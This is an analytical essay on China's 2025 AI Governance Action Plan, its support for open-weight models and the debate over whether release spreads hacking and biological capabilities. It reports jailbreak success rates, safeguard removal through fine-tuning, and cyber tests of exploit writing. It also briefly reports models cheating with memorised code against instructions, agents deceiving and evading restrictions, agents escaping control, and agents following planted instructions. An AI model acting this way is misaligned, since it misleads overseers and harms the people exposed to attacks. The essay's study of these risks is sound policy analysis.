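# Open source in China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan and the proliferation objection

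## What does the Action Plan say about open source, and why does China call it inclusive?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a 13-point policy document that China released on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual government-sponsored event in Shanghai. It covers international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI): computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety, and support for developing countries. One point concerns open source, the practice of publishing technology so that others can use, study and change it. Chinese officials and scholars present open source as a way to give more countries access to AI and a part in governing it.

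The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) is not binding. In the official English text, many sentences begin "We need to", and a few begin "We encourage" or "We support". The plan sets no deadlines, specifies no funding and creates no body to check compliance. It is also slightly unclear who issued it. The ministry's page lists the conference as the publisher, while *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang Zheng, 2025), a column by a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a joint release by China and "its international partners", though the plan names none. *The AI Action Plans*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, contrasts this with Washington's own AI plan, which the White House itself issued three days earlier, and considers the Chinese plan more useful as a sign of where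 Chinese policy is heading than as a set of instructions. That seems right, and it limits how much anyone can prove from the plan's wording.

### Open and closed models

An AI model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only as a service, through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), a way for one program to send requests to another. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request, charge more for it, or close the customer's account.

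Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Requests then stay on the machine running the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, such as legal documents or conversations in a language the developer neglected, for a small fraction of the original training cost. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

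"Open source" is an older and stricter term than "open weight". In software it means code that anyone may use, study, change and share. Many open-weight models do not meet that standard because their developers publish the weights but not the training data. Chinese policy texts use the term more loosely, and it now includes open-weight models such as those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

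### What point 5 contains, and what it leaves out

Just Security describes the plan as "replete with references" to openness and open-source AI. That is fair for openness, but the term "open-source" appears only five times in the ministry's text, all in point 5.

Point 5 of the Action Plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable open-source platforms" for sharing basic resources. It gives two economic reasons. Sharing makes it easier to invent things with AI and to use them, and it avoids "redundant investment", where many countries each pay to build much the same thing. The plan also calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and an open-source compliance system, presumably covering licences and legal duties, though it doesn't specify. Finally, it calls for better compatibility between upstream and downstream products and the "open flow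 of non-sensitive technology resources".

The plan never mentions model weights. The resources it names are technical documentation and API documentation, which companies that sell closed models routinely publish because customers need instructions. The "basic resources" it refers to might or might not include weights. A second English translation, which the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) published on the day of the release, says "foundational resources", which is no clearer. The plan is therefore compatible with the open release of powerful models, which Chinese companies were already doing, but it does not clearly ask for it.

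The Action Plan doesn't define "non-sensitive" either. It gives no test for what counts as sensitive and names nobody to apply one. A government could fully endorse point 5 and still withhold any technology it came to regard as sensitive, and China's export controls make this a practical possibility.

Other parts of the plan show what the openness is for. Point 2 calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which in 2025 brings to mind American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Point 4 is about helping the Global South, roughly the world's developing countries, in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Point 12 calls on leading AI countries to help with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets. Points 4 and 12 are therefore meant to give countries the means to use the technology that point 5 provides.

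The Action Plan covers safety in point 10, which proposes timely risk assessment, a testing and evaluation system, "categorized and tiered management" (stricter rules for riskier systems), and traceability systems "for AI services" to prevent misuse. Traceability of services fits closed models much better than open ones, because a company can trace who asked for what on a service it runs, but nobody can trace what someone does with a downloaded copy on a private computer. The Action Plan also never connects the tiers in point 10 to the openness in point 5, so a reader cannot tell whether a model in the riskiest tier should stay closed.

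The plan sets no thresholds of any kind, although more specific language was available. The evening before its release, a group of scientists in Shanghai published the Shanghai Consensus, a statement in which the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was closely involved. Geopolitechs reported that the group wanted developers to inform governments when a model reaches a critical threshold, such as the ability to help non-experts make biochemical weapons.

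### The argument for inclusion

Chinese officials tend to state the case for inclusion as a single claim, but it has several steps and they are not equally strong.

China's argument that open source is inclusive starts from the concentration of AI capability. Few countries can train a frontier model, because training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and the power and engineers to run them. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a few countries and leading companies as holding most of the advantage in computing power, data, models and standard-setting. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned when he opened the 2025 conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to the news report *China calls for global AI cooperation*.

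Everyone else therefore has to get AI from a supplier, and the supplier of a closed service sets the price and can cut off access. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks Beijing is betting on developing countries that cannot afford the leading American models. In mid-2026 the US government suspended access to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic over security concerns, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). Customers of a closed service can do nothing about such a decision, but it would not have stopped an open-weight model running on a domestic server.

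The remaining step is that people can adapt what they have downloaded. Yao's example is Malaysia, where a company called Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese AI chips, and where a national laboratory has adapted open models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, for the country's own AI platform. The Malaysians want to keep data and control at home. (They are doing it with Chinese chips and Chinese models, which is an odd sort of independence, and opponents of China's policy have noticed.)

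In *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025), a report in the state-run Global Times, Liang concludes that developing countries and smaller firms can now take part in AI innovation. He calls this "a fair sharing of development opportunities" as well as technical openness. The idea also has support from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who described open source as an important path to spreading AI capability widely, according to *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin.

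### Where the argument weakens

The first two steps hold up well, and events since 2025 have strengthened the one about withdrawal. But having a model's file is not enough to run it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. One copy therefore needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus power, cooling and people who can maintain the system. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026 and billed as the world's largest open model, is too large to be useful on a ministry's office computers.

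Countries without the hardware can rent it. Because anyone may host an open-weight model, several companies can offer the same one, which should push the price down and lets customers switch if a host drops out. That is a real advantage over a closed model with one supplier, but the customer is still buying a service. Small open-weight models avoid this problem but are less capable. Yao's own list of obstacles for developing countries includes poor infrastructure, weak support for local languages and limited capacity to govern AI, and free weights fix none of these by themselves. Points 4 and 12 of the plan call for infrastructure and training, but again commit no one to providing them.

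The claim about governing is weaker than the one about access, because access to a model doesn't give users a say in the rules for it. An official in Senegal who fine-tunes a DeepSeek model decides how that copy behaves, but has no say in what DeepSeek trains next or whether it releases the result. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, treats openness as a strategic choice by Chinese companies, and companies can choose differently later. Schaefer reports speculation that they will have to, since frontier training is expensive and the risks of release grow with the models' abilities.

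Some scholars doubt that the plan is inclusive. Jun Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, also writing from Fudan and on the whole sympathetic to the plan, concedes that its promises are "state-centric and lack operational substance", and that fair technology transfer has not gone beyond high-level declarations. The plan does lack operational substance, since its text sets out no mechanism for such transfer. Whether it is state-centric is more arguable, because points 1 and 13 invite companies, research institutes and even "individual citizens" to join in. But respect for national sovereignty is one of the plan's stated principles, and several contributors to *Reading between the lines*, a round-up by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expect sovereignty to prevail in practice. Including more governments may therefore do little for the people they govern. Iria Puyosa,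 one of those contributors, points out that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America often oppose Chinese-influenced data rules because they fear surveillance by their own governments.

### WAICO and Xi's speech

Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's answer to who writes the rules, on the day the plan came out. For a while it looked like a failure. In May 2026, Arindrajit Basu wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that developing countries were using Chinese AI products selectively and had not backed WAICO.

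That judgement was soon out of date. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Russia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Chinese official who privately described plans to expand the membership a good deal further. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running.

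RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body to which six of the founders belong, lists support for an open-source ecosystem among WAICO's main functions, along with technical standards and interoperability. Brazil's government mentioned joint scientific work on open-source systems when it joined. It is harder to tell whether membership will give a small country a real say, because the Chinese ministry's account of the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai but doesn't explain how members make decisions. Many countries also remain outside WAICO. In June 2026 the United States signed a rival AI Opportunity Statement with 35 countries, and bne IntelliNews noted that a person familiar with the American position had told Reuters that only Kazakhstan had joined both.

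President Xi Jinping announced WAICO's creation at the 2026 World AI Conference, the day after the signing. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said the world should seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. A companion plan from China's economic planning agency and other departments repeated the call for international open-source communities, according to China Daily's summary, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

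Xi also spoke at some length about the dangers of AI. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in the DigiChina forum, calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, though she doubts that he means exactly what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. Schaefer takes the speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open source, and expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xi discussed open source and danger in separate parts of the speech, much as the plan separates them into points 5 and 10, and did not explain how a government can keep control of a model that anyone can download.

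Oddly, critics of the plan's text have said little about that gap. Basu, Wu and the Atlantic Council's contributors write about state control, Chinese influence and missing detail. Just Security comes closest when it calls the safety language vague, but it does not object to open release itself and notes that Washington's plan also backs open models. Critics who worry about dangerous capabilities mostly focus on particular Chinese models and treat the plan only as part of the policy behind them.

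Two objections apply to the open-source policy as a whole. The proliferation objection is that open release spreads dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them, and that nobody can undo the release. The strategic diffusion objection is that open release increases China's power by getting other countries to build on Chinese technology.

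## Do openly released Chinese models spread dangerous capabilities?

The proliferation objection has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
2. Users can remove its safeguards.
3. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, or cut them off.
4. The models are good enough, or soon will be, for misuse to do serious harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the claims about recall, safeguards and monitoring, because they follow from how open release works. Whether the models are capable enough to do serious harm is an empirical question, and the answer has changed more than once since the Action Plan came out.

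### What the developer gives up

A developer that keeps its model closed can respond to misuse by banning the user, fixing the safeguard that failed, or withdrawing the model. Open release permanently removes all these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

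The claim about monitoring holds for a copy run on a private machine, but many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can log requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. A customer turned away by one host can still try another or download the weights.

Testers have found that recent Chinese models have weak safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested a DeepSeek model using a common technique for getting round refusals. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. When DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the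 safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, but the security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on offensive tasks and found that it refused none.

Those figures mostly measure how little effort the developers put into refusals. Developers could improve the refusals, but this would not do much to stop a determined user, because anyone with the weights can usually remove them with further training.

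### How capable the models are

The evidence is best for hacking, since a tester can run the model's attack and see whether it works. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This capability lag runs from when a closed model first reaches a level of ability to when an open-weight model matches it.

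AISI's estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. The second kind uses simulated company networks that require the model to complete many steps in sequence. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from initial access to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

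AISI puts less weight on the network result because it covers only a few networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. But the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds against one might still fail against a well-run company.

Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few days before the weights were due for release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. They also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in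 the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run whatever code they like. Kimi K3 achieved that on none of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

That was reassuring, but about a month later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later ran ExploitBench on the model. It scored an average of 8.34 out of 16, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws and GLM-5.2 on none.

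On the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 had scored only 0.61, well below its predecessor. In 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs, the model had never submitted anything for grading. The testers changed three settings in the software that passes information to the model, mostly related to whether it could see its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose more than thirteenfold. A low score on a test like this is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially because attackers with the weights can adjust the set-up as often as they like.

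High scores can also overstate a model's abilities. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem that the model can find flaws in code it has never seen. Its results in Irregular's test of multistage attacks are harder to dismiss. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report.

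### Did the lag predict an open-weight Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog's summary of AISI's results, reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent should have appeared between August and November.

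An open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview appeared, but the date depends on what counts as equivalent. If finishing The Last Ones once is enough, Kimi K3 qualified before its planned weight release on 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview and slightly ahead of the window. But Kimi K3 finished in only one of ten attempts. Its average of 17 steps is much closer to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, than to Mythos Preview's result. By that measure, the lag was about five months and Kimi K3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview.

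GLM-5.3 is the better candidate. In Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Its weights came out around the end of August, a little under five months after Mythos Preview. The forecast did well by these measures, but Z.ai's own figures show a wider gap. In their Reuters report on the launch, Baptista and Chen give GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later version.

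Relying on the same method next time would be unwise. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump seen with Mythos Preview. The estimate was based on two open-weight models and on closed models up to February, and the next jump may not spread at the same speed as the last few. Open models don't advance smoothly either, since GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score in two months. A company can also delay releasing a model or decide not to release it.

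The lag also varies with what people measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from Epoch AI, a research group. Lyptus Research used 291 offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI has measured general ability as well as hacking, for example in the test described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

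| Estimate by | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, in AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models generally | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |

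Even a reliable lag would not by itself show how dangerous open models are. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models lag by the same amount of time, they can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can, but that length doubles just as often.

### What does a release add?

Even if GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, its release might do little harm, because the people who would misuse it may already be able to do the same things another way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) brought this point into the debate as marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The paper found that most studies of open models had not made this comparison, and so could not show that release made things worse.

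In cybersecurity the reply has some force. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find, without using the models. But that comparison doesn't fit a criminal who lacks the researchers' skills. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most of the criminal economy back. Saxe thinks a private assistant could transform it by helping with many tasks at once and letting a person supervise a team of hacking agents without any company watching. On this account, the added risk from open models is whatever they let criminals do beyond what monitored closed models already allow, which is more than the comparison with skilled researchers suggests.

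The marginal-risk argument also gets weaker as models improve, if each release is measured against the previous one. If five successive releases each raise the expected harm by 10%, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total has risen by 61%. It makes more sense to assess what a series of releases adds together, and to look hardest at any model that can do something no earlier open model could. GLM-5.3 is such a model, based on the ExploitBench evidence. A second model of equal ability released next month would add much less risk, so one company or country achieves little by holding back if others release similar models.

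Hardware is an obstacle, but not a large one for an organised group. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). By the same arithmetic as for a trillion-weight model, running one copy takes at least 35 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, but they can rent or steal it. Running costs are low. The Japanese institute estimated about $17 per ExploitBench task for GLM-5.3 at commercial rates. AISI estimated, from the developers' advertised prices, that a full run at a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. These prices are for hosted services, whose operators could in principle monitor their customers, so a criminal who also wants privacy has to find the chips.

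The best reply to the objection is that open models also help defenders. Anthropic gave chosen partners access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it, but most organisations had no access. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reposted Wired article, points out that an open-weight model gives everyone else a cheaper way to scan their own systems. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack on itself, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

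Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly people install fixes, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users update. ExploitBench consists entirely of known flaws, so the ability it measures threatens mainly those who update late. A bank with a security team may benefit overall, but a small hospital or a ministry in one of the poorer countries the Action Plan is meant to help probably won't, because they have the fewest people to install updates.

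The months before an open model catches up are therefore valuable. AISI describes them as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay, which gave selected partners the model first, follows the same idea on a much shorter schedule.

### Biological misuse

Much less is known about biology, where the possible harm is worse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Using outside data, it puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If biology follows that pattern, open-weight models will reach the same level within a year. But AISI says its cyber results do not carry over to other fields, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Making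 a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as good laboratory advice. The public evidence doesn't settle whether any of the leading Chinese models has crossed the Shanghai Consensus's threshold of helping non-experts make such weapons.

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure whether its open-weight model, gpt-oss, would spread dangerous capabilities. Because released weights can't be recalled, its researchers tested a worst case before release by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's threshold for high risk, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models. This is a sensible way to measure the risk that a release adds. However, those existing models included Chinese ones, and a Chinese developer can now use gpt-oss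 as its own baseline, so the baseline can rise with each release.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model may be a more lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models kept their other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance from a search. The models tested were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

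Filtering looks much less promising for hacking. Writing exploits draws on the same skills as writing and repairing ordinary software, and a coding model without them would not sell. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability emerged in the later stages of training, after the model had processed most of its text, so removing hacking manuals from that text might not have prevented it. AISI thinks that no current method guarantees safety for open-weight models, but that several together could reduce the risk a good deal.

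### Misuse on record

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from tests, and there are few documented cases of actual misuse. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who broke into a cloud account and installed and used an open-weight model there, which meant they didn't have to pay for chips. The news report doesn't identify the model or describe any damage.

The better-documented cases that Saxe cites, including a cyber-espionage campaign largely run by AI agents, involved Anthropic's closed Claude models. Anthropic knows about those cases because it could see how customers were using its service, so they don't show that closed models are more dangerous in practice. If someone ran the same campaign on a private copy of GLM-5.3, no developer could notice, and investigators might never learn that a model was used. The shortage of known cases of open-weight misuse is some evidence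 that it has not yet been catastrophic, but very poor evidence that it is rare.

### What is specific to Chinese models?

Most of the objection applies to any open-weight model. OpenAI cannot recall the weights of gpt-oss any more than DeepSeek can recall its own. The objection is aimed mainly at Chinese companies because they release the most capable open-weight models. CAISI, for example, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date.

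Weak safeguards are a partial exception. Chinese models have done badly on safeguard tests, but not uniformly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's results on safeguards and security as "mixed", and *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards*, from the security company F5, found large differences among Chinese models. Safeguards depend on each developer's choices, which Chinese regulators could change more easily than the basic facts of open release.

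Chinese and American models have also both disobeyed instructions. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after being explicitly told not to, and Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Some American companies' agents had escaped their operators' control, but Reuters found no evidence that any of the agents in those studies had done so.

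The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is a risk to the people who adopt the models, whereas the proliferation objection concerns what adopters might do to others. CAISI's 2025 tests offer some support for the warning. Agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted for them to encounter. That result shows poor security, which an attacker of any nationality could exploit, but it is not evidence that anyone in China designed the model to work against its users.

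## Does open release extend China's influence?

The strategic diffusion objection is that free weights attract developers, whose products come to depend on Chinese models. This dependence would bring business to Chinese cloud companies and chipmakers, and in time give China more influence in technical standards and diplomacy.

*Open-Source AI in America*, from the American think tank R Street, calls China's open-source push "a calculated move to embed its technologies, influence, standards, and values" in the world's infrastructure. Williams (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, sees the possible start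 of a Belt and Road strategy for AI, a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy*, by the law professor Sharma (2026), gives the fullest version of this argument. It compares open models with the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold around the world on cheap Chinese state credit. The US government objected late. The approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks has reached $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a Huawei backdoor for spying. In Sharma's account, China gained customers who had to keep coming back and a leading position in the patents that 5G requires.

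### How many people use Chinese models?

The evidence is strongest for the claim that free weights attract developers. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025, at about the time China released the Action Plan, so the plan can't have caused the shift.

Downloads are a crude measure of use because automated testing systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of all downloads, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for about four-fifths of downloads of Chinese models. The most capable models can get few downloads. A month after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it had less than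 5% of the downloads that OpenAI's gpt-oss had a month after its own release, according to CAISI.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are new models made by adapting an existing one, and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. To measure use in science, Dunivin searched 21 million papers for the models researchers had worked with (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives a later download figure.

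| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of main language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% (1.15 billion; American models had 723 million) |
| Just Security | Hugging Face downloads | Year to August 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives | February 2026 | 70% |
| Lambert and Brand | Open-model traffic on OpenRouter, monthly top ten | January 2026 | 72.7% |
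| Dunivin | Papers using one model family, Chinese institutions | First half of 2026 | 37.1% |
| Dunivin | The same, no visible link to China | First half of 2026 | 9.2% |

The two download figures probably differ because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other models that don't produce text. The last two rows are the most useful for this objection because they separate China from everywhere else, and a global total can make Chinese models look more dominant abroad than they are. Researchers with no link to China used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones (18.5% of papers), and most used closed models. Papers take months to appear, so Chinese models' current share may be higher.

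Fedasiuk writes that Chinese models handled 30% of global AI workloads by the end of 2025. That figure is less reliable, because outsiders can't count the requests that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve directly.

There are solid individual cases of adoption. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as its foundation, and Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models are becoming the default for developers in much of the Global South and are popular even with leading Silicon Valley start-ups. The usual explanation is price. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes Chinese models as offering about 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. But they aren't always cheaper in practice. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, one American model matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average.

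### Does use become dependence?

The same adoption figures complicate the next step in the argument because they also show users leaving. Meta's Llama had 37.4% of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 and had dropped out of the top ten by August. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January, when a Xiaomi model released in December had 27.2%. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, but people who adapt models also moved away from Llama, whose share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026.

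Those moves have mostly favoured China so far, but they suggest that a lead in open models lasts only as long as new releases are good.

Sharma concedes that dependence is shallow today, since a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is free to switch. Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so it keeps working whatever Beijing does. Sharma argues that the real dependence is on the next release. Beijing has been considering export controls on AI, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes this as a signal that China could stop the outflow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

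An adopter cut off in this way would have an ageing model and would need to build the next version on another developer's model. That would be much less disruptive than replacing a phone network, but switching would become harder if specialised tools and trained engineers accumulated around Chinese models. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, which could contribute to this.

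### Clouds, chips and standards

Chinese companies hope free models will help them sell other things. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said would suit the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released a later model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running the same day.

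However, open weights run on anyone's computers. Sharma estimates that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and African national AI projects rely heavily on American clouds. This part of the argument depends on Qwen bringing foreign customers to Alibaba Cloud, but Sharma gives no figure for how many it has brought. The Huawei comparison fits better when a model is bundled with Chinese cloud services or chips, as when Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. But Washington has leverage over such deals too. In 2025, Malaysia's government announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

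The claim that open release gives China influence over standards has the least support. Companies can build a rival to Qwen without Alibaba's permission, whereas every maker of 5G equipment needs Huawei's patents. DeepSeek's number format isn't evidence of such influence, because it follows Microscaling, an open specification that AMD, Intel, Nvidia and four other companies published in 2023. WAICO gives China a diplomatic forum, but its members had many possible reasons to join, and the adoption figures can't show that free models were one of them.

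### Political bias and security flaws

Chinese models could also spread China's influence through their answers. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. DeepSeek's V3.1 did so at rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

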